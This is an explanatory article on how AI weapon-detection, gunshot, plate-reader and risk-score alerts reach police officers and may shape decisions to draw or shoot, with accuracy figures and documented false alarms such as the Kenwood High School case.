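# AI threat alerts and police decisions to shoot

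## What is an AI threat alert, and how does it reach an officer?

An AI threat alert is a software-generated message warning a police officer, before or during an encounter, that a person may be armed or dangerous. The software may watch a security camera for guns, listen for gunfire, read number plates, or rate people and addresses for risk. Officers increasingly arrive at encounters having already received such an alert. Officers sometimes shoot people who were holding a phone or nothing at all, and what the officer expected to find has some effect on how often this happens. Few researchers have tested AI threat alerts directly on police officers, so most claims about the alerts' effect are estimates from related evidence, such as experiments on what dispatchers tell officers and studies of machine advice in other lethal-force tasks.

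### From camera to officer

Suppose a camera covers a hospital car park at dusk, and a man takes a dark object out of his jacket. Software pulls frames from the live video, draws a box around the object, labels it a firearm and gives the label a score, say 0.87 out of 1. If the hospital has set its alert threshold, the score at which the software sends an alert, at 0.80, the alert goes out. Each of these stages can fail, according to *How AI Gun Detection Works* (2026), a guide from ROC, a company that sells such software. A poor video stream can drop frames, and the detector can miss a small or half-hidden gun. A threshold set too low lets false alarms through, while one set too high causes the software to miss real guns. If the alert contains only a single still, the recipient doesn't see the frames in which the object looked more like a phone.

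Next, a person checks the alert before anyone tells the police, a step called human verification. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) calls for this check after every alert, because none of the systems that the state's schools use or are considering can identify a weapon with complete accuracy. The reviewer may work for the school system's security office or for the vendor, which sells the service as an extra. At ZeroEyes, a vendor, an operator sees the image with a green box around the supposed gun, enlarges it, and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks a false positive. The company says the visual check takes under one second. A reviewer who is 60 percent sure presses the same button as one who is certain, so whoever receives the alert sees neither the reviewer's doubt nor the software's 0.87.

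Someone, often an operator at an alarm-monitoring centre, then has to call the police. The Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025), a voluntary standard from an American alarm-industry body, includes wording for the call. It sorts alerts into five groups: A for an active shooter, B for a weapon that a person has confirmed, C for a weapon that no person has confirmed, D for vaguer signs of a threat, and E for cases that need no call. In group B, the operator announces a "Human Confirmed" notification. In group C, the sample wording is "Analytics Confirmed", which suggests a second check but may refer only to the original detection. Elsewhere, the standard inconsistently defines group C as a detection that neither humans nor analytics have confirmed, and one passage lets analytics alone confirm a group B alert. A dispatcher who hears the word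 "confirmed" therefore can't be sure that a person has seen a gun.

The standard also lists sixteen items for the operator to pass on, including the permit number and directions to the site, but not the software's score. The operator mentions whether video exists, which does not mean the dispatcher can see it. Even a simple score has proved hard to send from one computer to another. The Monitoring Association's scale for burglar alarms runs from 0 (no call to police) to 4 (a confirmed threat to life). In its guide, The Monitoring Association (2023) reported that the version of the electronic dispatch protocol with fields for that score had no launch date, so centres had to send the score in a separate update message.

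The report changes again at the 911 centre. Jessica Gillooly, a researcher who has worked as a 911 call-taker, describes the process in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (2020). The call-taker can't simply forward what the caller said, and has to choose an incident type from a fixed list in the dispatch software. Each type has its own priority, and none is for incidents that are probably harmless. Trainers often teach call-takers that sending too large a response is a smaller mistake than sending too small a one. The dispatcher then has to be brief, because officers and dispatchers compete for time on the radio.

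Gillooly studied the recordings of one call about two men forcing a front door. The caller repeatedly told the call-taker that she didn't know what was happening, and mentioned the men's suitcases as a reason to think they might live there. The radio broadcast described a "possible" break-in by two suspects who "have suitcases", but left out that they might live there. One call from a person is weak evidence about machine alerts, but the alarm operator's report goes through the same call-taker and the same list of incident types, and it has already lost most of its doubt by the time it arrives. Gillooly also cites older studies in which officers at some centres downgraded between 20 and 40 percent of crime calls after seeing the scene.

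So the officer who arrives at the hospital car park may have heard only "man with a gun, dark jacket". The picture is on a reviewer's screen and the score is in a log file. If the dispatcher left out "possible" for brevity, the officer has no way of knowing that anyone was unsure.

A correction must follow the same route as the alert, but it starts later. Under the Monitoring Association's standard, the operator calls 911 first and then contacts the premises, within the time allowed by the customer's instructions or the monitoring centre's policy. If there is no emergency, the operator must cancel the police response, and the cancellation has to pass through the 911 centre and over the radio before the officer meets the man in the dark jacket.

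People can also miss a cancellation on their phones. In Baltimore County, Maryland, designated safety staff review alerts and decide whether to cancel them, but other administrators and staff also receive them "for awareness purposes", as Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone zooming in on the picture on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. Someone who misses the cancellation can still call the police, which sends the alert down the chain again as a report from a worried person.

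### What alerts are about

The alert in the example is about an object. Weapon detection on camera video finds only guns visible to the camera, so its alert concerns something in plain view, probably in a hand. A walk-through scanner can detect a gun at the bottom of a bag. Both alerts can reach a dispatcher as "Weapon Detected", though approaching someone with a gun in their hand is very different for an officer from approaching someone with a gun in their bag.

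Some sensors detect gunfire by sound alone, and others by sound together with the infrared flash from the muzzle. Their alerts give an event and a place, but not who fired or whether that person is still there. The wording of an alert can hide this gap. The Monitoring Association's standard puts a gunshot in group A if an acoustic sensor detects it and a human or analytics confirms it. For group A, the operator begins the call by saying they are "calling with an Active shooter event". Some systems also monitor speech and send an alert when a person says they have a gun.

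A plate reader produces an alert when its software reads a plate and finds it on a list, for instance of stolen cars or of cars linked to wanted people. The alert can be wrong because the software misread a character or the list is out of date. Even when the alert is right about the car, the driver may have borrowed it and have no connection to the reason it was listed.

Other alerts concern the history of a person or an address. Dispatch systems have long stored such warnings. In Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, the dispatcher checks the history flag on an address and relays whatever seems relevant, and responders can attach validated warnings of a possible hazard to police. These warnings become outdated. *Caution Notes in Mobile Enterprise* (2021), a bulletin from the Warren County Emergency Communications Center for police and fire crews in Ohio, says the notes are accurate only if agencies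 report when one no longer applies, and the centre sends them lists of addresses to check. Graham's police training tip, *Caution with CAD Terminology* (2017), warns that some kinds of entry have no standard criteria. People type in most of these flags and the software only displays them, so they are a borderline case of an AI threat alert. A risk score, which is a number, colour or flag rating how dangerous a person or address is thought to be, clearly counts as one when software works out the rating. Both kinds of alert are based on past information and contain no observation of what the person is holding now.

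### When alerts arrive

Most alerts about objects and sounds reach officers through the dispatcher, minutes before the encounter. Others appear as the officer approaches, such as a caution note on the patrol car's screen or a plate-reader match on the vehicle ahead. Vendors are also shortening the dispatch route. Security Informed's *ZeroEyes AI Enhances RapidDeploy Safety Solutions*, a trade-press announcement, describes alerts that can reach nearby officers before the 911 call gets to the dispatch centre, with access to the image that the reviewer approved. Restoring the image is a real gain, but officers may also set off before a dispatcher has had any chance to question the report.

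An alert could also arrive during the encounter, on a display in front of the officer's eyes or through an earpiece, but this is rarer. Officers often decide whether to fire less than a second after a hand starts to come out of a pocket, so a message in the ear at that moment would compete with what the officer is seeing. A message received five minutes earlier has already changed what the officer expects the hand to be holding, and most current alerts work this way.

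What a dispatcher tells officers beforehand can affect their decisions at the scene, an effect called dispatch priming. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2019) tested 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator and found that they relied heavily on the dispatcher's information when they faced an ambiguously armed person. *Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) studied this outside the simulator, using the fact that 911 calls are assigned to call-takers more or less at random, so more alarmist and calmer call-takers get similar calls. For calls about mental health or public assault, high-priority coding in dispatch made an officer about 42 percentage points more likely to code the call as high priority at the scene, according to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). Gillooly measured how officers classified the incident, not whether they were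 quicker to draw or fire.

### Four outcomes and two thresholds

Any yes-or-no judgement about whether a weapon is present has four possible outcomes. The table applies both to the software, which alerts or does not, and to the officer, who shoots or holds fire.

| | Weapon present | No weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert, or shot** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert, or no shot** | Miss | Correct rejection |

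The software and the officer can reach different judgments about the same person. If the software raises a false alarm and the officer makes a correct rejection, an unarmed person goes through a frightening few minutes but isn't shot. If the officer makes a false alarm too, the officer shoots that person.

"Hit" is a term from the study of detection and does not imply approval. Many Americans carry guns lawfully, and an officer who shoots one of them may have committed a crime, even though the table counts the shooting as a hit. US police may use deadly force when a reasonable officer in the same position would have probable cause to believe that the person poses a threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. A jury weighs all the relevant facts and circumstances (Lee, 2021, *Officer-Created Jeopardy*), including what the officer had heard on the way to the scene.

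How far an alert deserves belief depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which a weapon is really present. Take some invented but not outlandish numbers. A camera system examines 100,000 objects in people's hands, and ten are guns. The software catches 90 percent of the guns and wrongly flags one harmless object in a thousand. That yields nine hits and about 100 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 9 out of 109, or about 8 percent. In general, with *b* for the base rate, *H* for the share of weapons that set off an alert and *F* for the share of harmless objects that do:

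positive predictive value = (*H* × *b*) / (*H* × *b* + *F* × (1 − *b*))

When guns are rare, *b* is tiny and false alarms far outnumber correct alerts, even if the software mistakes only one harmless object in a thousand for a gun. For the same reason, a score of 0.87 means an 87 percent chance that the man in the car park has a gun only if somebody has checked the scores against what people there were actually holding.

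Human review can increase the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers reject nine in ten false alarms and keep every real gun, about 19 alerts remain, and 9 of them, or 47 percent, are correct, compared with 8 percent before review. An officer should treat reviewed and unreviewed alerts very differently, but both can arrive as the same two-word message.

Figures for positive predictive value are hard to find, and some published numbers are easily mistaken for them. The Baltimore Banner, citing the Inspector General's findings, reported that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that staff received in Baltimore County's schools required a call to law enforcement. That figure roughly measures how often an alert mattered to the police. It doesn't give the share of alerts in which the software was wrong, because an object can be worth a second look, or be a convincing replica, without requiring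 officers.

Raising the alert threshold is the other way to reduce false alarms, but it makes the software miss more guns. Suppose that with a stricter setting the same software catches only seven of the ten guns but flags just ten harmless objects. Its positive predictive value rises to 41 percent, but it misses three guns instead of one. A school that is most worried about missing a gun will set the threshold low and rely on the reviewer to catch the false alarms.

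An officer's decision threshold is how much evidence of a weapon the officer needs before shooting. Unlike the alert threshold, which is a software setting that applies equally to every image, it varies between officers and in the same officer from one night to the next. Researchers have to infer it from the pattern of a person's errors, using a measure called the criterion.

The worry about AI threat alerts is that hearing one lowers an officer's decision threshold, so that the officer fires after a glimpse of something dark in a hand that would not otherwise have been enough. Changing the software's alert threshold would not directly alter that effect. An officer who hears only "weapon detected" doesn't know whether the alert threshold was 0.60 or 0.95, and will presumably react the same way to both, at least until the officer learns from experience how often the alerts are wrong. The setting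 does change how often an officer approaches an unarmed person with a decision threshold lowered by an alert.

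## Where are these systems used, and how accurate are they?

Nobody has a full count of the systems in use. In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, Blad (2026) reported that no US federal agency tracks AI weapon detection even in schools, so most usage figures come from the companies that sell it.

Accuracy figures are even scarcer. City auditors have checked gunshot sensors against police records, but those sensors only locate a noise. The most detailed public figures for gun-detecting cameras, whose alerts point to a person, come from a single school district in Maryland.

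### Cameras that look for guns

Camera gun detection runs on a building's existing security cameras. Omnilert, a Virginia company, has its software in more than 600 schools across 50 districts, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Its competitor ZeroEyes also has customers outside education, including the Las Vegas area's transit agency, which uses the software at all its transit centres. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* cites a May 2026 EdWeek Research Center survey in which roughly a quarter of school districts used AI camera monitoring to flag weapons or fights. Some of those districts may be looking only for fights.

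ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. It is hard to judge the software's accuracy from that total because it doesn't separate real guns from fake ones or include the number of false alarms or missed guns.

The school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, bought Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the following spring. Flags that pass the alert threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who forward some of them to the district. When the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in October 2025, fifteen people received the notification, and ten of them worked for the county police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. Police can therefore see an alert before the school's safety staff have finished checking it.

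Maryland's Inspector General for Education examined the system after that incident. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the inspector found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software initially flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district required a call to police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would lead to about 400 alerts to the district and fewer than four calls to police.

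The 96 percent figure is more useful for judging the software. The company's own monitoring process dismissed 24 of every 25 flags, so anyone who received the raw flags would nearly always be told of a gun that wasn't there. Four students who sued Omnilert, the county and others in November 2026 cite the inspector's investigation in alleging that more than 99 percent of the district's alerts were false positives. They count every alert that didn't need the police as a software error. Neither the 96 percent nor the 1 percent figure reflects guns the software missed.

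A security official in a neighbouring district with the same software told the inspector's office that his programme had recorded no false positives as severe as the one at Kenwood. He credited the practice of sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals. His account is encouraging about that procedure, but it covers only severe incidents. The software there may flag just as many harmless objects, with trained staff dismissing the alerts.

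The best-known miss happened in Nashville in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed a student at Antioch High School, which was using Omnilert's gun-detection software. The company told Undark that the shooter never brandished the gun in view of a camera with gun detection switched on. If so, the software had no gun to recognise, and the miss resulted from the choice of cameras. Testing the software on pictures of visible guns would not measure this kind of miss. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed how much the product depends on camera placement, lighting and distance.

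The magazine Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detection works, in schools or anywhere else. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how valid they are in the real world. In 2024, a team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil reviewed about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapon identification and found 13 about computer vision in schools and other public spaces. The team also noted persistent false positives and trouble detecting small weapons such as knives.

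### Scanners at the door

An entry scanner checks for concealed weapons, which a camera can't detect. The Evolv Express, the best-known model, passes low-frequency electromagnetic fields through clothing and bags, and its software classifies objects by their material, size and shape. When it flags an object, a screen at the entrance shows a coloured box over the part of the body where the object seems to be. Staff can then search the person or the bag. If the scanner mistakes a laptop for a gun, this usually annoys the student and causes a short queue, but patrol officers aren't alerted.

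Evolv told Undark that its technology screens 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings. Schools have bought other brands too. Hempfield Area School District in Pennsylvania has used OpenGate walk-through detectors in its secondary schools for two years, and in September 2026 it was adding them to all five elementary schools for $121,000 (WPXI, *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems*, 2026).

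In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that Evolv had misrepresented what its scanners could do. Evolv had advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, and beat metal detectors on speed, accuracy and false alarms, while cutting labour costs by 70 percent. The failures the agency cited included a scanner missing a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a school stabbing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

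Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let some school customers cancel their contracts. Blad reported that five of the 65 districts offered this option took it. The low number is weak evidence that customers were satisfied, because a district that cancels has to find something else to use at its entrances. The case was about advertising, and the limits on Evolv's claims don't tell schools how often its products make errors.

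Many districts report repeated alarms on spiral-bound notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles, which suggests that the false alarm rate is high. Officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through, so staff can see what set off the sensor.

SecurityInfoWatch reported that AI systems installed in Nashville's schools after the Antioch shooting had detected at least six guns by March 2026. The article describes the new equipment as similar to the system that had failed at Antioch, but at least one of the guns can't have been found by a camera looking for visible weapons. Blad reported that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old on March 6 after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. Keeping six guns out of classrooms is a substantial result for one city, but we can't calculate the systems'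 accuracy from it without knowing how many students they stopped for nothing and how many guns they missed.

### Wi-Fi sensing

Wi-Fi sensing is meant to find hidden weapons without a scanner or camera. CurvePoint, a company spun out of Carnegie Mellon University, tested its version at Hempfield Area High School. Small sensors near the entrances measured how people and their belongings disturbed the radio waves, and software looked for patterns it associated with weapons. The system could alert school staff by text, email or a dashboard.

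A Pennsylvania high school disabled CurvePoint's weapons detection software after it had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The hope was for 95 percent accuracy, enough to make the system the school's main weapons check, but the superintendent said the result was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site, never an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges". The point about the trial's purpose is fair, and the district is getting its money back.

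The 95 percent target is itself odd. If it meant clearing 95 percent of unarmed students, a system that met it would still raise about 50 false alarms every morning at a school of 1,000.

### Gunshot sensors

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones. Software flags noises that might be gunfire and locates their source by comparing the time and angle at which the sound reached several microphones. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to send an alert. In 2021 the system was running in more than 100 US cities. Chicago, then the company's largest customer, switched it off in September 2024.

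The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how the city handled ShotSpotter alerts. Each alert appeared in an app used by police analysts, the city's emergency communications office and officers with police-issued smartphones. An analyst reported it to the communications office, which sent a patrol unit, but officers with the app could also respond directly. Police orders gave alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress and warned officers that one or more offenders might still be there.

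The inspector's staff reviewed what officers recorded after each of the 50,176 alerts that the city dispatched between January 2020 and May 2021. The police response ended in a report of a probable gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome. The most common outcome, at 70.5 percent of those recorded, was a catch-all code for "other police service".

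Officers who answered an alert found something to confirm it about one time in ten or eleven. The other 91 percent of alerts were not necessarily all false alarms, because someone can fire into the air and drive off, and an officer searching in the dark can miss a shell casing. The data also included alerts tagged as duplicates, which probably lowers the share that were confirmed, because several alerts about one shooting may have led to only one crime report. On the other hand, the 4,556 include about a thousand reports of unlawful use or possession of a weapon, and finding an illegal gun on somebody doesn't prove that the noise was a shot.

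Few of the responses led to a recorded stop. The inspector's staff could match 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, to at least one report of an investigatory stop, in which officers briefly detain someone on suspicion. The 1,056 alerts led to stops of 1,740 people, with these results:

| Recorded at least once after the alert | Alerts | Share of the 1,056 |
|---|---|---|
| Pat-down | 825 | 78% |
| Search | 342 | 32% |
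| Arrest | 244 | 23% |
| Gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

Officers who stopped someone after an alert usually checked that person for a weapon, but usually didn't find a gun. The true number of these stops may be higher, because Chicago's records were so poor that the inspector's staff couldn't link many stop reports to any alert.

Those unlinked reports are more relevant to the decision to shoot. The staff found 1,366 that mentioned ShotSpotter without matching an alert, and read a sample of 72. In ten of them, officers who weren't responding to an alert cited the number of past alerts in the neighbourhood as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. In one case, a man swore at officers and had something heavy in the front pocket of his hoodie. The officers wrote that they believed the object might be a gun because of the many ShotSpotter alerts and gang activity nearby.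 They patted him down and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who had dropped a gun while running away.

Those officers used old alerts about noises to interpret an object in a stranger's pocket. If many of the alerts were wrong, the neighbourhood's reputation came partly from the software's errors, and because of that reputation officers frisked people who had never been near a shooting. Ten reports can't show how common this was, especially as the sample included only reports that mentioned ShotSpotter. They also concern the decision to frisk, which requires much less evidence than the decision to fire. Still, they are direct evidence from working officers that alerts can change how they interpret an ambiguous object.

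New York's results were close to Chicago's. The city comptroller's auditors found that police had confirmed shootings for between 8 and 20 percent of alerts in the months they reviewed. In June 2023, the share was 13 percent of 940 alerts, The Independent reported. The company contends that the audit used the wrong measures, according to Smart Cities Dive. An unconfirmed alert can be a real shot, but the objection would be stronger if the company's contract had a better measure of confirmation. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that ShotSpotter met its contractual targets most of the time, and that those targets focused on missed shootings. The contract has no penalty for false alerts, according to the Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, so the company has good reason to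 send an alert whenever it is unsure.

The case for accepting so many unconfirmed alerts is that residents often don't report gunfire. The Chicago inspector cites a 2016 Brookings Institution study, which found that only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call reporting shots. But that study took its count of gunfire from ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts would have made that percentage too low. The inspector also cites a study of St. Louis that found no significant reduction in crime attributable to the sensors. Police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 percent after the sensors were installed, so officers went much more often to places where they had been told to expect a gun.

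### Plate readers, risk scores and faces

Some plate readers are fixed to poles, and others are mounted on patrol cars and alert the officer driving without going through a dispatcher. Plate readers are very common in the United States, where Flock Safety, a large supplier, says it has customers in more than 5,000 communities.

Nearly all the cars that license plate readers photograph are of no interest to police. The California State Auditor reported in 2020 that 99.9 percent of the 320 million plate images stored by the Los Angeles Police Department were of vehicles that weren't on a list of wanted vehicles when the camera read them. A misread plate causes a false alarm only if the wrong number is on the list. That is rare for any one car, but false alarms add up over millions of cars. In a trial that police in Vallejo, California, ran and described in 2018, more than a third of the matches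 from fixed readers were misreads. An officer can catch a misread by comparing the photograph with the plate ahead, but the comparison doesn't help if the list is out of date.

There is much less evidence about risk scores. In Fresno, California, police tried a product called Beware, which searched arrest reports, commercial databases and social media while officers were on their way to a call, and rated people and addresses green, yellow or red. The Washington Post described the trial in January 2016. At a public hearing, a councilman asked the police chief to look up the councilman's own rating. He was rated green, but his home address was rated yellow, perhaps because of someone who had lived there before. The company treated its formula as a trade secret, so the chief couldn't explain the yellow rating and outsiders couldn't test how often a red rating was right. An officer sent to the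 house would have seen the same yellow rating without an explanation. The trial is now ten years old and is weak evidence of how a modern score would perform.

Face recognition could attach such a warning to a person the officer is looking at. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras made by Axon that compare faces with a list of about 7,000 people, including people police had flagged as violent or as armed and dangerous. The Associated Press reported that officers would not see the matches during the trial and that staff would review them later. This lets the department count wrong matches before any officer acts on one. Most school districts did not do this kind of testing before they started using gun detection.

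Danger alerts already go directly to officers' phones. ShotSpotter did this in Chicago, and a link between ZeroEyes and the dispatch company RapidDeploy is meant to do the same for camera alerts.

### State laws

Blad reported that by late March 2026, Georgia's House had passed a bill requiring weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools. The bill would let schools use ordinary metal detectors, but most of the debate was about AI systems. Similar bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island had not reached a full vote in either chamber, and a Tennessee legislator had proposed grants for districts that wanted to try the technology.

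These bills mainly concern entrances, so they favour scanners over cameras, and a scanner's alert normally goes to someone who can open the bag. Having that person there depends largely on funding. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant in Ohio, told Blad that states may pay for the equipment at first but overlook the ongoing costs of software contracts, upkeep and staff. Georgia lawmakers suggested that districts use their existing safety grants, but an official in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, said many districts had already committed that money to school police.

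## What has happened when alerts were wrong?

By far the best-documented wrong alert came from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. School and police safety staff cancelled it within about two minutes, but police arrived 17 minutes later with guns drawn. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, the police released body-camera video, and four students sued in November 2026, so we can trace how the alert passed from person to person.

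### Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home after football practice and eating Doritos. He told The Baltimore Banner that he put the empty bag in his pocket when he finished. A security camera had a view of the group, and Omnilert's software flagged something in Allen's hand as a possible gun.

According to the inspector's report, which The Baltimore Banner quoted, the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews reported that the object's reflective surface also contributed. Most headlines gave a slightly different explanation, that the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. If the inspector is right, the error could easily happen again without any crisps, since people hold phones and wallets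 in much the same way when they put them in a pocket.

The students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. Omnilert's monitoring staff dismissed 24 of every 25 objects that the software flagged in the county, so either a score of 90 percent was unusual or the scores greatly overstated the probability of a gun.

Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Baltimore Banner that the monitoring team verified this alert and forwarded it within seconds because the image closely resembled someone holding a gun. He said it still looked like a gun to most people, even once they knew it wasn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to share the picture, citing its privacy policy. Under the alarm industry's standard, an operator could have reported this alert to a 911 centre as "Human Confirmed".

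Baltimore County Public Schools published the following timeline in a joint statement with the county police and a councilman:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct. |
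| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". |

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector said that viewing an alert this way could lead a user to overlook a cancellation. The principal told investigators about then trying to contact safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

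Even after watching the video and enlarging the picture, the principal still thought the alert was worth reporting, while the safety staff dismissed it in less than two minutes. Training may explain the difference. District officials told the inspector that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector's office couldn't verify this because the district had no attendance logs.

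The rules also seem to have been unclear. The school system's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but later that week she said administrators were expected to work directly with central security staff. In Charles County, Maryland, only the security team receives Omnilert's alerts, so a principal would normally hear about an alert from someone who had already assessed it. The team's director usually sends principals a picture of the flagged student, asks who it is, and contacts the parents if the student was playing with a toy weapon.

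Accounts differ on how the report reached the patrol officers. The joint statement says only that the resource officer called the precinct. The students allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert and that the officer forwarded it to county police, according to *Omnilert*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The patrol officers had some chance to question the screenshot if they saw it. If they heard only "a suspicious person with a weapon", they could not tell that the report came from software or that anyone had rejected it.

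The police department already had the correct information. Its facilitator had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the precinct got the call, and ten of the fifteen people who received the original notification worked for the department. But the precinct received the cancelled alert as a new report from a fellow officer about a person with a weapon.

Body-camera video shows officers ordering several people to the ground, then handcuffing and searching Allen, WMAR-2 News reported. Allen said officers pointed guns at him and bent him over the hood of a police car. According to the students' complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed and searched them,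 and found no weapons.

According to the complaint, one officer said after the searches, "It's the Omnilert," and another told the boys, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." If the second quotation is accurate, that officer thought the encounter could have gone much worse if a frightened teenager had run.

The timeline, the principal's mistake and Allen's handcuffing rest on official findings, statements or video. The 90 percent score, the forwarded screenshot, the number of officers and their remarks are allegations that no court has ruled on.

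The inspector also found that Omnilert had shown no bias when it flagged Allen, who is Black, because the software analyzes objects and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which can't be determined by examining the software.

County police said the officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be a fair defence of the individual officers, but it makes the information they received more important. The software created a report of a person with a weapon when no passer-by had seen anything alarming. The officers might have drawn their guns just as quickly if a passer-by had made the same report, so the case doesn't show that officers react more strongly to software than to people.

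### Parkville and the clarinet

A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county on a Friday evening. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Police said they were responding to an Omnilert alert, so this time they knew the source. The brief public account doesn't explain what the camera captured or why the reviewers failed to stop the alert.

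In December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student with a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. One of the company's reviewers approved the alert, the school went into lockdown, and police arrived expecting someone with a rifle. They found the student, who had dressed in camouflage for a themed costume day. ZeroEyes defended sending the alert, arguing that the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

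At both Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, the first human reviewer made the same mistake as the software. This isn't surprising, because the reviewer was looking at an image the software had selected for its resemblance to a gun, and in ZeroEyes' case the object already had a box drawn around it. A reviewer can easily reject an umbrella, but the images that are hardest for the software are often hard for people too. Human review therefore removes most false alarms but lets through some of the most convincing ones, which are also the most likely to make an officer expect a gun.

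Kenwood had a second review, and it worked. The Florida police had to find out for themselves that there was no rifle.

### Fireworks in Chicago

In January 2024, Chicago police responding to a ShotSpotter alert fired at and missed an unarmed youth who had been setting off fireworks. The alert was false, and the police then mistook the youth for a threat. Of the false alarms described here, this one comes closest to the outcome that critics of these systems fear most.

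The alert gave only a sound and its location, so officers had to decide for themselves whether the youth had fired the supposed shots. The department's standing warning that offenders might still be at the scene made them more likely to conclude that the youth had.

If the fireworks set off the alert, both the software and the employee who listened to the recording mistook them for gunfire. But fireworks also flash and bang in front of the officers who arrive, so police who had received no alert might have fired too. A neighbour's 911 call about gunshots could also have sent them to the same place expecting gunfire. So the case is stronger evidence that a wrong alert can lead police into a dangerous encounter than that the alert itself made anyone quicker to shoot.

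### Wrong plate matches

Police can also draw their guns after an alert that doesn't mention a weapon. In August 2020, officers in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam and four girls from her family, the youngest aged six, after a plate reader matched her car to a stolen vehicle. Officers drew their guns, ordered the family to lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed Gilliam and some of the girls.

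The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana. Its plate number matched the one on Gilliam's Colorado car, so the camera had read the plate correctly. The error was treating the number as a match without checking the state or the type of vehicle. An officer could have caught the error by comparing the record with the car ahead.

In Española, New Mexico, in 2023, officers stopped Jaclynn Gonzales and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a plate reader apparently misread their license plate and flagged their car as stolen. Gonzales's lawyers said the software had read a 2 as a 7. The officers could have seen this error by reading the plate in front of them.

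A stolen-car alert is only indirectly a threat alert. The software flags a possible property crime and doesn't report any danger, but police commonly treat a stop of a suspected stolen car as high-risk and approach with guns drawn in case the driver is armed. They would probably have responded in much the same way to a correct match, so the error affected whom they stopped more than how they behaved.

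These cases also had no reviewer like the Kenwood safety staff. A plate reader can alert a patrol officer directly, so the officer is the first person who can check the match, often while driving behind the car.

### The miss in Nashville

An alert system can also fail to send an alert, as Omnilert's did in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The gunman killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, and then himself.

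Omnilert says the gunman never brandished the gun in view of a camera with detection switched on. An injured student's lawsuit alleges that the company didn't adequately disclose the system's limits. Both accounts are consistent with a gap in what the cameras could see, but they differ on whether Omnilert had properly warned its customers.

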